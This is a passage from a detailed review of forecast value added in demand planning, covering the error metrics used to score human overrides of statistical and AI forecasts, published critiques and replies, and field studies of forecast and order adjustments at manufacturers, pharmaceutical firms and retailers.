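A value below 1 means the overrides reduced the error. For the two products together, the ratio is 4 / 21, or 0.19. The errors are added up in units, so big sellers dominate the result. A company that wants every product to count equally can calculate the ratio for each one over many weeks and take the geometric mean, which treats halving the error and doubling it as equal and opposite. With ratios of 0.1 for the drum and 2 for the descaler, the geometric mean is 0.45. An ordinary average would be 1.05, which would make the overrides look slightly harmful.

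No measure of absolute error works well for products that usually sell nothing. Joannes Vermorel, chief executive of the supply-chain software company Lokad, has pointed out that zero is very often the most accurate forecast for them, even when it makes little sense. For example, a spare part might sell one unit in three weeks out of ten. A baseline forecast of 0.3 units a week is right on average and has a mean absolute error of 0.42. A planner who changes it to zero lowers the error to 0.30, so the override has a positive FVA even though it predicts that the part will never sell.

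Nicolas Vandeput, who organised the VN1 competition, uses a score that penalises this. It adds the absolute error to the size of the bias, both as percentages of demand. The baseline has an error of 140% and no bias, so it scores 140%. The forecast of zero has an error of 100% and a bias of 100%, so it scores 200%. By this measure, the planner made the forecast worse.

### How companies have used it

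At the mattress maker Tempur-Pedic, Eric Wilson ran a process in which people updated the statistical forecast with what they knew about the market. According to Gilliland, Wilson stopped forcing salespeople to adjust every forecast and challenged them to "beat the nerd in the corner" by improving on the computer's figures. They then made fewer of the changes they had made only because the process required them. The better process probably had a lower override rate.

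Cisco put FVA on its senior managers' dashboards and used it to decide which products were worth forecasters' time and which could use a naive forecast. Amway reported FVA monthly by product, with an analysis of how forecastable demand was, to give managers realistic expectations. Gilliland took most of these accounts from conference talks by company staff, and people seldom present their failures at conferences. He gives error figures only for Newell Rubbermaid.

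Dworak, Sahamie and Young (2022), in *Forecast Value Added*, describe how the toolmaker Hilti introduced the measure to demand planning teams in several markets. They found it challenging to launch a metric in a large planning organisation, and relied on training and feedback from planners to get it adopted. The calculation is a subtraction, but planners have reason to be wary of the result because it could show that their work is useless.

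### When the planner is forecasting something else

FVA is a fair test of a planner only if she was trying to predict the quantity the company scores her on. At the retailer that Fildes and Goodwin studied, upward changes raised the MAPE from 32% to 65%, an FVA of −33 points on the usual calculation, and 83% of them were too large or in the wrong direction. But the forecasters were often adding a stock buffer, for example by raising 500 to 550, and Fildes and Goodwin concluded that MAPE was an unfair measure of their changes.

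Quantile loss is a better test of a stock level. For a 90% quantile, the level that demand should stay at or below nine times out of ten, each unit of forecast above demand adds 0.1 to the loss and each unit below adds 0.9.

| Demand | Absolute error, forecast 500 | Absolute error, forecast 550 | 90% quantile loss, forecast 500 | 90% quantile loss, forecast 550 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 480 | 20 | 70 | 2 | 7 |
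| 500 | 0 | 50 | 0 | 5 |
| 560 | 60 | 10 | 54 | 9 |
| Mean | 26.7 | 43.3 | 18.7 | 7.0 |

Raising the forecast to 550 has an FVA of −16.7 on absolute error and +11.7 on 90% quantile loss, which treats a missed sale as nine times as costly as a leftover unit. In this example, 550 is the better forecast if a missed sale costs more than twice as much as a leftover unit.

This doesn't prove that the retailer's forecasters were doing a good job. They had never decided what probability of running out was acceptable, so there was no agreed quantile to score them on, and they had never checked whether their changes led to too much stock or too little. A colleague could also easily have mistaken 550 for expected demand. Fildes and Goodwin recommend estimating the most likely demand first and then adjusting for the costs of forecasting too high or too low. If the forecasters had recorded 520 as likely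 demand in a promotion week and 550 as the stock they wanted, the retailer could have scored the first number on absolute error and the second on quantile loss.

Clear definitions may not be enough to keep targets from influencing forecasts. In the experiment by Fahimnia and colleagues, a 98.5% service-level target inflated forecasts despite explicit instructions. The researchers expected a weaker effect for bread with a shelf life of one day, since unsold bread is waste, but the effect did not weaken. Participants who saw the high target forecast bread sales 5.1% above the statistical benchmark in ordinary weeks and 5.9% above it in promotional weeks, whereas those who saw no target forecast 0.7% and 4.6% below it. The paper's introduction gives 313 participants, but its six groups add up to 368.

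The target also affected the size of the errors. For the long-life product in promotional weeks, the average distance from the benchmark was 3.5% without a target and 7.7% with the high target. People with one to five years in the industry were more biased than those with none. A company that found such errors in its own FVA report might conclude that its planners knew too little about the market, even though knowing the service target had caused part of the error.

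### Doherty's critique and the replies

Conor Doherty's critique, published in *Foresight* in 2024, began as a post on the website of Lokad, where he is head of communication. Lokad sells software that automates supply-chain decisions, and its *Show me the money* (2024) argues for completely automated forecasting and decision-making. The company therefore has a commercial interest in criticizing a measure that might justify keeping planners' overrides.

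Foresight printed the critique alongside five commentaries by Jeff Baker, Stefan de Kok, Igor Gusakov, Marina Sologubova and Vandeput. Baker, who has his own commercial interest because he runs a supply-chain consultancy, also defended FVA against Vermorel in a debate that Lokad hosted and Doherty moderated.

Doherty argues that FVA cannot separate insight from luck. If marketing raises a forecast because of a new slogan and sales go up, the score is positive whether the slogan worked or a competitor ran out of stock. He concludes that there are only "lucky/unlucky tweaks", however long a company collects data. Baker replies that planners should state the assumptions behind each change so that the company can check them a month later. His earlier paper, *Maximizing Forecast Value Added through Machine Learning and "Nudges"* (2021), proposed a threshold to separate beneficial overrides from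 damaging ones, and a model that predicts an override's FVA from its characteristics.

Doherty is right that a good score does not confirm the planner's reason, but he goes too far in saying that only luck remains. If a planner's changes reduce the error in 40 of 52 weeks, the chance of doing that well by tossing a coin is below one in 10,000. She knows something useful, even if she explains it badly. Her reasons matter when the company has to decide whether to trust her on an event unlike any in her record. For that decision it needs the written assumptions Baker asks for, which few companies seem to have.

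Doherty also thinks planners' changes are hardly worth measuring because algorithms forecast better. He cites the M5 competition on Walmart sales, in which all of the top 50 methods used machine learning. Baker answered that 92% of the entrants did worse than a simple exponential smoothing benchmark. Both figures come from comparing algorithms with one another, so they don't settle whether a planner who knows that a hotel has closed can improve on a forecast made without that information. Answering that requires field studies of overrides.

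His objection about money is stronger. A more accurate forecast is worth something only if it leads to a better decision, and often the decision stays the same. Suppose the wholesaler's supplier sells only full pallets of 120 drums. With a forecast of 100 a week, the order-up-to rule gives an order of 87 drums, and with a forecast of 110 it gives 117. The wholesaler buys one pallet either way. If weekly demand is 110, the planner who raised the forecast has eliminated the error, but the warehouse receives the same stock. In a simulation by Johann Robette, described in Foresight, better accuracy likewise did not guarantee a financial benefit.

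Baker cited a survey of eight consumer-goods companies. For each 1% reduction in forecast error, they saved $1.7 million per $1 billion of revenue on discounts, obsolete products and other costs of excess stock, and about $1 million on lost sales and other costs of shortages. He didn't make clear whether 1% meant one percentage point or one hundredth of the existing error, which would be only 0.4 percentage points if the error were 40%. An average over eight companies also can't show what one planner's changes were worth. Baker argued more convincingly that purchasing, manufacturing and transport all make their own decisions after the forecast, so nobody can calculate the return on the forecast alone. That is a good reason to judge forecasters on accuracy, but it also means that forecast value added doesn't measure financial value.

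Gilliland acknowledged part of this in his 2010 book, where he doubted that a one-point improvement would justify hiring an analyst to review every forecast. A company could go further by running its ordering rule on both the baseline and the final forecast, then comparing the cost of leftover stock and missed sales under each.

Doherty also objected that FVA evaluates single-number forecasts, while the sensible way to handle uncertainty is to estimate a range of possible demand and the financial result of each possibility. Baker said that good practice already includes prediction intervals, and that ordinary safety stock formulas account for the size of forecast errors. He also pointed to de Kok's "stochastic value added", a version of FVA for probabilistic forecasts. In *A Critical Review of Forecast Value Added*, de Kok (2023) had proposed changing the formula, the underlying error measure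 and the way companies separate different kinds of error.

The objection applies to how companies usually calculate FVA, since the subtraction works with any measure of error, including the quantile loss in the retailer example. But Vermorel said, probably correctly, that people in sales and marketing are not going to edit probability distributions by hand. He would have them tell a specialist what they know, and the specialist would build it into the algorithm and could immediately test it on past data. Baker did not object to automating inputs that prove useful, but thought that some events are too unusual to model and still need an expert's judgment.

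Forecast value added could also be gamed. Doherty cites Goodhart's law, that an indicator stops being useful once it becomes a target, and imagines a sales department that alters forecasts just to look valuable. This tactic would work poorly because arbitrary changes to a sound forecast usually make it worse, so over time the department would earn a negative score.

There are better ways to raise FVA without improving the forecast. If the person who overrides the forecasts also maintains the software, she can let the baseline get worse. In the stairstep example, a rise in the baseline's MAPE from 40% to 45% would raise the overrides' FVA from −2 to +3 with no change in the final forecast. A planner whose company uses MAPE can also raise FVA by forecasting low. If demand is equally likely to be 50 or 150, a forecast of 100 has a MAPE of 67%, and cutting it to 50 lowers the MAPE to 33%, although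 the average error in units stays the same. Patrick Bower, in an opinion piece in the 2025 issue of *Foresight*, doubts that forecasters exploit this asymmetry and thinks other factors influence them far more.

Baker recommends discouraging unnecessary changes. He recalled a demand review in which the head of sales asked if there was any new information about a product, heard there was none, and left the statistical forecast unchanged. He also said that Kraft Heinz tracks a "low-touch forecasting percent" to limit how often people change forecasts. That figure could become a target too. A planner whose bonus depended on it would have a reason to leave the detergent forecast at 100 even after learning that the hotel had closed.

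## Whether changing forecasts makes them more accurate

In 2025, Fildes and colleagues pooled and reanalysed about 147,000 forecasts from six earlier research projects and found that planners' changes typically improved accuracy and reduced bias for only just over half of SKUs. The earlier researchers had asked different questions and analysed their data in different ways. Fildes and colleagues examined the same questions in every dataset, including when planners changed a forecast, whether the change helped, and whether a bigger change meant the planner had better information.

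The results behind the overall figure vary widely between datasets. Fahimnia and colleagues, citing a 2023 preprint of the reanalysis, give a range of 16.5% to 84.4% for improvements in accuracy and 37.5% to 77.5% for improvements in bias. They don't say what these are percentages of, but they are most naturally read as shares of SKUs. If so, planners made forecasts more accurate for about one product in six in one dataset and about five in six in another.

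Half is also less impressive than it sounds, because a planner with no information the software lacks will improve many forecasts by luck. Suppose the software forecasts 600 units, and its errors are normally distributed with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 100. A planner adds 50 units for no good reason. Her forecast of 650 is closer to demand than the software's whenever demand is above the midpoint, 625, which happens 40% of the time.

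| Units added for no reason | Chance that the change helps | Average error before | Average error after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 49% | 79.8 | 79.9 |
| 50 | 40% | 79.8 | 89.6 |
| 150 | 23% | 79.8 | 155.9 |

A planner who made tiny, random changes would improve about half the forecasts she changed and do almost no harm. Counting the SKUs whose forecasts became more accurate is a slightly harder test, because each SKU's result averages many changes, but small random changes would still improve accuracy for nearly half the SKUs.

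A success rate also ignores how much each change gains or loses. At the British pharmaceutical company, only 51.3% of the changes made in review meetings improved the forecast, according to Fildes and Goodwin (2021), in *Stability in the inefficient use of forecasting systems*. But the successful changes tended to be larger, and the median percentage error fell from 17.3% to 14.3%. Across the three manufacturers in the four-company study, Fildes and Goodwin found that overrides lowered the MAPE by 3.6 percentage points on average. (The retailer's forecasters were often estimating a stock level, so its result isn't comparable.)

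Results were worse at another drug company, where head office produced statistical forecasts for products in seven categories and local managers in 35 countries could change them. Franses and Legerstee describe this process in *Does experts' adjustment to model-based forecasts contribute to forecast quality?* Their later paper, *Do experts' adjustments on model-based SKU-level forecasts improve forecast quality?* (2010), concluded that the managers' forecasts were at best as good as the model's and more often worse.

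### Raising a forecast and cutting it

Lowering a forecast improves accuracy more often than raising it does. The four-company study found this pattern at all three manufacturers, where more than a third of upward changes went in the wrong direction. In an example from Fildes and Goodwin, the software forecasts 600 units, the planner raises this to 650, and customers buy 580. The error grows from 20 units (3.4% of sales) to 70 (12.1%), so the FVA is −8.6 percentage points.

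A change in the wrong direction always adds its full size to the error, in this case 50 units. A change in the right direction can also increase the error. If customers had bought 620, raising the forecast from 600 to 650 would have increased the error from 20 to 30. A change in the right direction reduces the error only if it is smaller than twice the gap between the baseline and demand.

If the manufacturers had avoided half of the increases that moved forecasts in the wrong direction, accuracy would have improved by 7 percentage points. If they had banned increases and kept the cuts, their overrides would have lowered the MAPE by more than 20 points instead of 3.6.

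Fildes and Goodwin checked whether planners had simply mistimed promotions, expecting sales to jump earlier than they did, and found no evidence that they had. They blame optimism, encouraged by colleagues in sales and marketing. Baker, who analysed 703 overrides in research at MIT in 2018, puts more of the blame on pressure to match the company's financial goals. The two explanations call for different remedies, because a planner who is too hopeful might learn from past errors, while one who raises forecasts to match the annual budget may already know they are too high.

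Part of the 20-point gain could come from MAPE's tendency to favour low forecasts. Fildes and Goodwin avoided this problem in their 2021 paper on the pharmaceutical company. They divided the final forecast's error by the baseline's for each SKU, took the geometric mean of these ratios and subtracted it from 1, so an FVA of +20% means that the changes cut the error by a fifth.

| Size of change | Increases | FVA of increases | Cuts | FVA of cuts |
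|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 10% | 570 | −10.6% | 683 | +3.4% |
| 10% to 50% | 620 | −2.8% | 613 | +25.1% |
| 50% to 100% | 120 | −9.9% | 79 | +69.5% |
| Over 100% | 99 | −8.7% | | |
| All sizes | 1,409 | −10.7% | 1,384 | +20.1% |

Cuts still do much better than increases, so MAPE alone does not explain the pattern. The figures in individual cells are less reliable. For increases of 50% to 100%, the paper's text gives −26.3% but its table gives −9.9%. The increases and cuts add up to 2,793, but the paper reports 2,034 changed forecasts. The rows above leave out nine cuts to zero, which were among the worst errors in the data.

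### Whether bigger changes are better

About a third of the changes in the four-company study were smaller than 10%. In *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments*, the full journal paper on that study, Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2009) found that these small changes did little good and often damaged accuracy, while larger changes tended to improve it. Fildes and Goodwin's explanation is that planners make a large change only when they have a good reason, because senior managers will notice if it goes wrong.

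Simple arithmetic supports this. Adding 150 units to a forecast of 600 for no reason nearly doubles the average error, so planners whose large changes reduce the error must have useful information. This doesn't mean a planner should make her changes bigger, because the size of a change reflects how strong her information is, and increasing it doesn't make the information stronger.

The rule that larger overrides are better often fails for increases. At the pharmaceutical company, increases of every size made the forecasts worse. When Baker sorted his overrides into four groups by size, the smallest quarter made little difference, larger cuts tended to help, and larger increases reduced accuracy. A company that exempted all large changes from review would therefore let through some of its worst ones.

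*What drives the quality of expert SKU-level sales forecasts* (Franses and Legerstee, 2011) found that experts who stayed closer to the model had smaller errors, which seems to contradict the pattern. But it measured the size of the expert's error, whereas the other studies measured how much the error changed. A product with steady sales gives the expert little reason to depart from the model and is easy to forecast anyway, so small changes to the forecast and small errors would go together even if the changes achieved nothing.

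*Humans vs Large Language Models* (2023) reports an experiment in which raising forecasts was associated with lower errors on average. Participants forecast sales under promotions and other influences, and they left few forecasts unchanged. Raising a forecast is the right response if promotions lift sales and the baseline doesn't fully allow for them. But planners in companies also raise forecasts when there is no such reason.

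Baker proposes dividing the size of an override by a measure of the product's normal variation, such as the standard deviation of sales after removing trend and season. If the detergent drum's sales fluctuate by 20 a week, adding 5 drums scores 0.25 and adding 60 scores 3. The 5-drum change is too small to distinguish from noise. At a sporting goods retailer, a model using this score, the direction of the change and the baseline's past accuracy correctly predicted about 80% of the time whether an override would add enough value to pass a set threshold. How good that is depends on how many overrides failed. If 70% did, predicting failure every time would have been right 70% of the time.

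### What prompts a change

Planners are supposed to override the software when they have relevant information that it lacks. In the 2025 reanalysis, Fildes and colleagues found only weak evidence that planners used such information effectively. Planners appeared instead to respond to cues that were irrelevant or less helpful in predicting demand. In *Judgmental adjustments of computer-based forecasts*, a talk on the same data, Fildes and Goodwin (2024) named a large error in the previous forecast and a bias towards optimism among the reasons for changes.

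A planner's last change can also predict her next one. Franses and Legerstee (2009), in *Properties of expert adjustments of model-based SKU-level forecasts*, found that the changes at the drug company were largely predictable, and that an expert's own earlier change carried about three times as much weight as the model's past errors. For example, suppose that

next change = 0.6 × last change + 0.2 × last model error

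where the error is sales minus the model's forecast, and the weights are invented to keep the ratio of three to one. If the planner added 30 units last month and sales then came in 15 above the model's forecast, the equation predicts that she will add 21 this month (18 + 3).

An outsider could have made most of that change with a spreadsheet. If overrides mainly reflected fresh news about customers, last month's change would be a poor guide to this month's. Some persistence is reasonable, because a promotion can run for two months or the software can be slow to adjust after a customer leaves. But the data would look the same if planners habitually added 30, or if they corrected the model after every bad month when its latest miss was only noise.

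The forecast meetings at the British pharmaceutical company show how this happens. Managers discussed the last three months of sales in detail and looked for a cause behind every change. When someone asked why sales had been higher in November than in October, a colleague replied that wholesalers always stocked up in November, then remembered that sales had not risen the previous November. Fildes and Goodwin think a few real successes made the problem worse, because managers who had correctly foreseen an event the software missed also lost faith in its forecasts for ordinary months, when it was missing only random variation that nobody could have predicted.

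The company's forecasters had already used their judgment before those meetings. They believed that sales followed a curve over a product's life, but their software drew straight trend lines. They tried different lengths of sales history until the line looked right, then sometimes moved it with the mouse. The company recorded the result as its baseline and kept no copy of the automatic forecast, so Fildes and Goodwin estimated it by running similar software on the same products. The hand-fitted baselines had a median error of 14.5%, against 14.8% for the simulated automatic ones, so the forecasters' adjustments made almost no difference to accuracy.

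The company had bought the system around 1997 and kept it until 2015, despite a project to improve its forecasting. Fildes and Goodwin attribute this to the benefits for the vendor and the company's managers. The vendor could sell a standard product because customers adapted the forecasts themselves. Product managers could show off their knowledge of the market, and senior managers received figures that seemed to come from an advanced system. The company's error measures were rudimentary, so nobody had good evidence that the changes were a waste of time. In an earlier survey by the same researchers, only 44% of forecasters claimed to check whether their interventions improved accuracy.

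More information doesn't necessarily make people's adjustments more accurate. Fahimnia and colleagues describe a 2023 study by Sroginis and colleagues in which people adjusting promotional forecasts relied on recent sales uplifts and the current statistical forecast, and sometimes ignored important information about past promotions. Those who received forecasts from a model that already accounted for promotions often misread them and changed them too much, probably in part because they counted the same promotion twice.

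### Correcting the planner's change

If planners make the same mistakes repeatedly, a company can estimate the mistakes and correct for them. The four-company paper developed models to remove such biases, and Fildes and colleagues report in the 2025 reanalysis that a debiasing procedure applied to the changed forecasts was effective. A simple version scales each change by a weight, w:

corrected forecast = baseline + w × (final forecast − baseline)

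Suppose a planner's increases added up to 1,000 units over the past year, but demand on those occasions exceeded the baseline by only 400 in total. Her increases get a weight of 0.4. If her cuts removed 1,000 units and demand fell short of the baseline by 900, they get a weight of 0.9. In the 600-unit example, her increase of 50 is reduced to 20, so the corrected forecast is 620. If customers buy 580, the error is 40 instead of 70. The correction reduces the error from a change in the wrong direction, but the forecast is still less accurate than the baseline, which would have been off by 20.

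The same formula can be written as (1 − w) × baseline + w × final forecast. This is a weighted average of the two, so several findings about combining forecasts are relevant to debiasing. In their 2010 paper, Franses and Legerstee concluded that the managers did poorly because they put too much weight on their own contribution. In *Experts' adjustment to model-based SKU-level forecasts* (2011), they found that reducing this weight made the forecasts more accurate. *Combining SKU-level sales forecasts from models and experts* (2009), a study of about fifty experts, found that a weighted average of the model's and the expert's forecasts was usually the most accurate. The experts whose forecasts deserved the most weight had more experience and made only modest changes to the model's forecasts.

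Averaging the model's and planner's forecasts works best when demand falls between them, which researchers call bracketing. If the model forecasts 600, the planner forecasts 700, and demand is 650, each forecast is wrong by 50 and their average is right. Franses and Legerstee found that the best weights became more equal as bracketing became more common.

A newer approach, integrative judgment learning, uses an algorithm to build people's judgment into the forecast. *A Planner-centric Approach to Judgmental Forecasting* (van Hove, 2024) reports research by Brau and colleagues in which this approach did better than ordinary overrides and other integration methods in the laboratory and, in most cases, in the field.

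Planners could undermine these corrections once they know about them. If the company counts only 40% of an increase, a planner who wants 50 more units can ask for 125. Weights estimated from last year's changes would then be wrong for this year's, and could also be wrong after a new planner takes over, so the company would have to keep re-estimating them. It also needs to record both the planner's original figure and the corrected one, or it will measure the effect of its own correction instead of the planner's change.

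### When the baseline comes from machine learning

Much of this research used older statistical methods as the baseline. Those methods forecast from patterns in past sales. Machine-learning models can also use prices, discounts, weather and holidays, so planners have less information that the software lacks.

The effect on FVA could be large. Suppose the drum's forecast errors have a standard deviation of 40 units. Events the planner knows about, mostly promotions, contribute a standard deviation of 30, and the rest is unrelated noise. Variances add, so the noise has a standard deviation of √(40² − 30²), or 26.5. A planner who judged every event perfectly would cut the error by about a third. If a better model accounts for promotions, and the events that only she knows about contribute a standard deviation of 10, the total error falls to √(26.5² + 10²), or 28.3. Perfect judgment could then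 reduce it by only about 6%. If she kept making the same unnecessary tweaks, they could easily outweigh that gain.

Research on promotions fits this reasoning. *Hierarchical Neural Additive Models for Interpretable Demand Forecasts* (2024) cites evidence that changes made for promotions can help, particularly when the model doesn't explicitly include the promotion. Fahimnia and colleagues mention an experiment by De Baets and Harvey in which people received statistical forecasts that fully included promotional effects. The bias in people's own forecasts almost disappeared, and their random error fell by 20%. This shows that a better baseline improves the final forecast, but not how much people's changes improved on that baseline.

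The largest dataset with an AI baseline comes from a European retailer. *Evaluating human behaviour in response to AI recommendations for judgemental forecasting* (Khosrowabadi, Hoberg and Imdahl, 2022) analysed 30 million daily forecasts from 2019 for individual products in individual stores. Planners' changes did not improve accuracy on average. Their large increases were often inaccurate, while their large cuts were generally more accurate but less common. Price, freshness and discounts were important factors in the changes. A model can take these factors into account, so planners may often have been adjusting for things the software had already included.

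Planners may still help under some conditions. *Human–Artificial Intelligence Collaboration in Prediction* (Revilla, Saenz and colleagues, 2023) reports a retail field experiment that compared three ways of dividing the work between people and machine-learning forecasts for about 1,888 SKUs. Human intervention contributed most at long horizons with low uncertainty and was least likely to help at short horizons with high uncertainty.

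The result on uncertainty may arise because planners have more noise to mistake for a pattern when demand is hard to predict. It is still surprising, since managers might expect to need human judgment most in those conditions. The result on horizons has some support from the drug company, where experts' changes reduced accuracy at every horizon but did the least harm at the most distant ones. Planners may be better at knowing the company's plans for next season than at predicting next week's sales.

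Planners seem to notice when their software improves. McKinley, Brau and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI Change How Demand Planners Adjust Forecasts?*, ran two laboratory experiments and analysed about 575,000 observations from a multinational retailer that was replacing a traditional model with an AI system. People made smaller changes to forecasts as the algorithm improved. They also reacted more strongly to poor forecasts from AI, which the researchers attribute to higher expectations.

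McKinley and colleagues report that planners at the retailer made larger changes to AI forecasts than to the old model's, but that labelling forecasts as AI had no such direct effect in the laboratory. The retailer introduced the new system as part of a wider transition, so the label may not explain all of the difference. Planners might have needed time to learn what the new model took into account. The results concern the size of the changes, and smaller changes do not necessarily mean higher FVA.

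Better baselines probably leave planners less to add. Baker also found that accurate statistical forecasts were hard to improve. Most of the evidence so far comes from comparing different companies, products or tasks. A direct test would measure the same planners' FVA before and after a company upgraded its software, and compare the change with that of planners who kept the old system.

### Why companies get different results

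A company's industry explains little about whether changing its forecasts makes them more accurate. Changes made drug forecasts worse more often than not in the database Franses and Legerstee used, but they helped modestly at the British pharmaceutical company. Fahimnia and colleagues cite a 2010 study by Syntetos and colleagues, which found that changes improved accuracy in another pharmaceutical dataset.

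The quality of the baseline is a more likely explanation. If a company's software ignores promotions, a planner can achieve a high FVA just by reading the promotions calendar. A company with excellent software may show no gain even if its planners are more skilled. FVA therefore measures planners relative to their software, so using it to rank planners at different companies would be a mistake.

Companies also differ in what they record as the baseline. At the British pharmaceutical company, FVA measured from the recorded baseline includes only the effect of changes made in review meetings, because forecasters had already replaced the automatic forecast. At a company that saved the automatic forecast as its baseline, FVA would also include the effect of the forecasters' earlier changes.

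Incentives and timing also affect whether changes improve accuracy. Forecasters who expect trouble over stockouts have a reason to forecast high, and in a survey cited by Fahimnia and colleagues, 63.9% of forecasters thought that forecasting too low was the costlier mistake. The same paper also cites research in which late changes did not consistently improve accuracy, even though planners should know more as the sale approaches. A company that scores its forecasts two months ahead may reach a different conclusion about whether changes help than one that scores them a week ahead.

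### What past forecasts cannot settle

A company that keeps records of its software's original forecasts can compare the error with and without each change, so it doesn't have to find a similar product whose forecast nobody changed. This works as long as changing the forecast doesn't affect sales.

Changing a forecast often makes it more accurate, and can do so by influencing sales. Suppose a sales manager raises the forecast for drum sales from 100 to 120, then spends the week phoning customers to reach it, and sales come to 118. The change seems to have cut the error from 18 drums to 2. But without the change, the manager might have made fewer calls, and sales might have been 100, as the software predicted. In that case, the final forecast was accurate because the manager treated it as a target. A higher forecast can also lead the company to hold more stock, which allows sales it would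 otherwise have lost.

Past data also cannot show how planners would respond to a new rule. The calculation that banning increases would have improved the manufacturers' MAPE by over 20 points assumes that everything else stayed the same. Under a real ban, planners might choose a different stretch of sales history to push the baseline up, as the pharmaceutical forecasters could do with their software. They might also stop making cuts that they could no longer reverse. Fildes and Goodwin consider a ban unrealistic in most companies and recommend better market information and more care.

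An experiment can answer some of these questions by letting planners override forecasts in some cases but not others. Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele describe one in *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs*, which covered 24 merchants and 17,476 SKUs at a spare parts retailer. Letting merchants override the forecasts that went into the inventory algorithm raised profit by an average of 4.92% compared with leaving the algorithm alone. They also had data on accuracy, and found that a forecast's performance need not translate into profit.

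## Whether changing orders improves stock and profit

Accuracy and profit can diverge. A forecast is correct if it matches the quantity customers go on to want, but whether a planner was right to change an order also depends on what the order costs, what day it arrives, how much space and staff time it takes up, and whether any of it is thrown away.

*DeepStock* (Xie, Hao and colleagues, 2026) describes an ordering system at the Chinese e-commerce company Alibaba and measures its results in two ways. The stockout rate is the share of days on which demand uses up all the stock. Turnover time is average end-of-day stock divided by average daily sales. If the detergent wholesaler ends an average day with 200 drums and sells 100 a week, its turnover time is 14 days.

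A planner can usually reduce stockouts by ordering more of everything, or reduce stock by ordering less, but improving one makes the other worse. To judge such overrides, a company has to decide how much extra stock a given reduction in stockouts is worth. In one set of tests, Alibaba trained its system to treat a one-percentage-point cut in the stockout rate as worth about two days of turnover time. By that standard, overrides that reduced stockouts from 5% of days to 3% would justify up to about four extra days of stock. Profit would combine both measures, but calculating it requires the number of missed sales, which companies can't observe directly. Xie and colleagues give this as a reason why Alibaba doesn't score its orders on cost.

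### The order nobody placed

A company can compare both a planner's changed forecast and the original with sales, but when she changes an order, it sees the results of only the changed one. Suppose a shop sells ready meals that last a day, earning £2 on each meal sold and losing £3 on each one left unsold. It starts the day with none in stock, and its software proposes an order of 30.

| Manager's order | Sold | What an order of 30 would have done | Effect of the override |
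|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 34 | Sold 30 and missed 4 sales | −£10 |
| 40 | 40 | Sold 30 and missed at least 10 sales | +£20 |
| 20 | 17 | Sold 17 and wasted 13 | +£30 |
| 20 | 20 | Unknown | Between −£20 and +£30 |

In the first row, the override prevented a stockout but still lost money, because the four extra sales earned £8 and the six leftover meals cost £18. In the last row, the shop sold out, so its sales records don't show how many more meals customers wanted. The cut prevented ten leftover meals if demand was exactly 20, but lost the shop ten sales if demand was 30 or more. It raised profit only if demand was below 26.

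Most goods keep for longer than a day, which makes it harder to work out what would have happened under the rejected order. Suppose the wholesaler's buyer raises the drum order from 87 to 107. The following week, the software counts the extra 20 drums as stock and, if nothing else has changed, proposes 20 fewer than it otherwise would have. The supplier delivers the same total over the two weeks, but 20 drums arrive a week early. A company that scored only the first order would mistake this early delivery for a permanent increase in stock.

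Customers who find an empty shelf may buy another brand, and suppliers may take longer to fill a large order. Anyone who simulates the rejected order has to make assumptions about both.

### Moving deliveries to quieter days

In *Ordering Behavior in Retail Stores and Implications for Automated Replenishment*, supermarket managers across five stores often brought orders forward from peak days to quieter ones. The researchers concluded that the managers improved on the automated system by considering the cost of handling goods in the store and the extra sales that come from keeping products in stock, both of which the system ignored.

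Suppose a store's staff can shelve 400 cases a day in normal working hours. The system schedules 200 cases for Tuesday and 600 for Friday, so Friday's delivery requires four hours of overtime, which costs £72. The manager moves 200 of Friday's cases to Tuesday. The store then holds them for three extra days at 2p per case per day, which costs £12. The override saves £60 overall, but a company that counts only the cost of holding stock would record it as a £12 loss.

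Product characteristics such as case size relative to demand, available shelf space and demand uncertainty helped to explain which orders the managers moved. Predictable changes to a forecast are usually a bad sign, but predictable changes to an order may reflect a burden that recurs every week, such as the time it takes to shelve a large delivery.

When managers correct orders in a predictable way, a company can also build the correction into its software. The researchers fitted a rule to the managers' behaviour and used it to modify the system's orders. The rule spread the handling work more evenly than the managers had and kept average days of inventory similar. The approach comes from an old theory that managers' decisions are sensible on average but inconsistent, so a rule based on them can outperform the managers.

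The evidence on handling costs is indirect, because the researchers inferred the managers' motives from the orders they moved, and the managers may simply have preferred quieter Fridays. The comparison between the rule and the managers also covers workload and stock but not profit. A more even workload benefits the company financially only if it reduces overtime or gives staff time for other useful work.

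### Cutting an order after a stockout

Managers sometimes respond to an empty shelf by ordering less. One explanation is censorship bias, the mistake of treating sales as demand when a product has run out. Suppose a shop has 10 meals in stock, sells all 10, and turns away 4 more customers. Demand was 14, but the sales record shows 10. A manager who takes 10 to be the demand will think an order of 14 is excessive and cut it to 10. If 14 customers come again the next day, the shop will sell 10 and run out again, and the manager will think his estimate was right.

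Software that learns from raw sales can make the same mistake. The usual remedy extrapolates from the rate of sales before the stockout. If the shop is open for 14 hours and sold its 10 meals in the first 10 hours, the estimate of demand is 14 meals. Alibaba also uses the time of the stockout to estimate demand. Managers may therefore disagree with the software most strongly after a stockout, when only the software has allowed for the missed sales.

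*Discretion in Automated Supermarket Replenishment*, a study in *Manufacturing & Service Operations Management*, looked for this behaviour at an upmarket European supermarket chain. It analysed 20,787 daily ordering decisions for packaged meat and ready-made meals in three stores. In each store, one employee per product group saw all the software's proposals and could confirm or change them. The employees' only variable pay was a bonus based on annual store profit, so they had no obvious financial reason to keep too little stock.

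| | No stockout in the past week | Stockout in the past week |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed orders | 9,361 | 1,982 |
| Employee cut the order | 14.6% | 20.7% |
| Employee raised the order | 6.1% | 3.5% |
| Employee left it unchanged | 79.3% | 75.8% |

Employees who had just run out of a product were more likely to cut the next order and less likely to raise it. Products that run out may differ from others, so the researchers adjusted for the size of the proposed order, the product's price, the weather, the store and other factors. After these adjustments, a recent stockout raised the probability of a cut by 1.9 percentage points (95% interval 0.2 to 3.7). The average probability of a cut was 8.6%, which is lower than the rates in the table because it includes decisions where the software proposed no order and there was nothing to cut.

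The employees also tended to cut proposals that were large compared with their recent orders, which psychologists call anchoring. This difference in size predicted cuts better than a recent stockout did. A large proposal and a recent stockout can occur together, since software that allows for missed sales may propose an unusually large order after a stockout.

When employees cut an order, the model's estimated probability of a stockout was 37% if the product had recently run out and 15% if it had not. The model's coefficients suggest that most of this gap exists because products that have just run out tend to run out again even when nobody changes the order. Perhaps 30% of the gap is specific to cuts made after a stockout.

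The researchers then asked what would have happened if the chain had blocked some of the cuts. They used data from two other stores a year later, where employees made 842 cuts, 154 of which led to stockouts.

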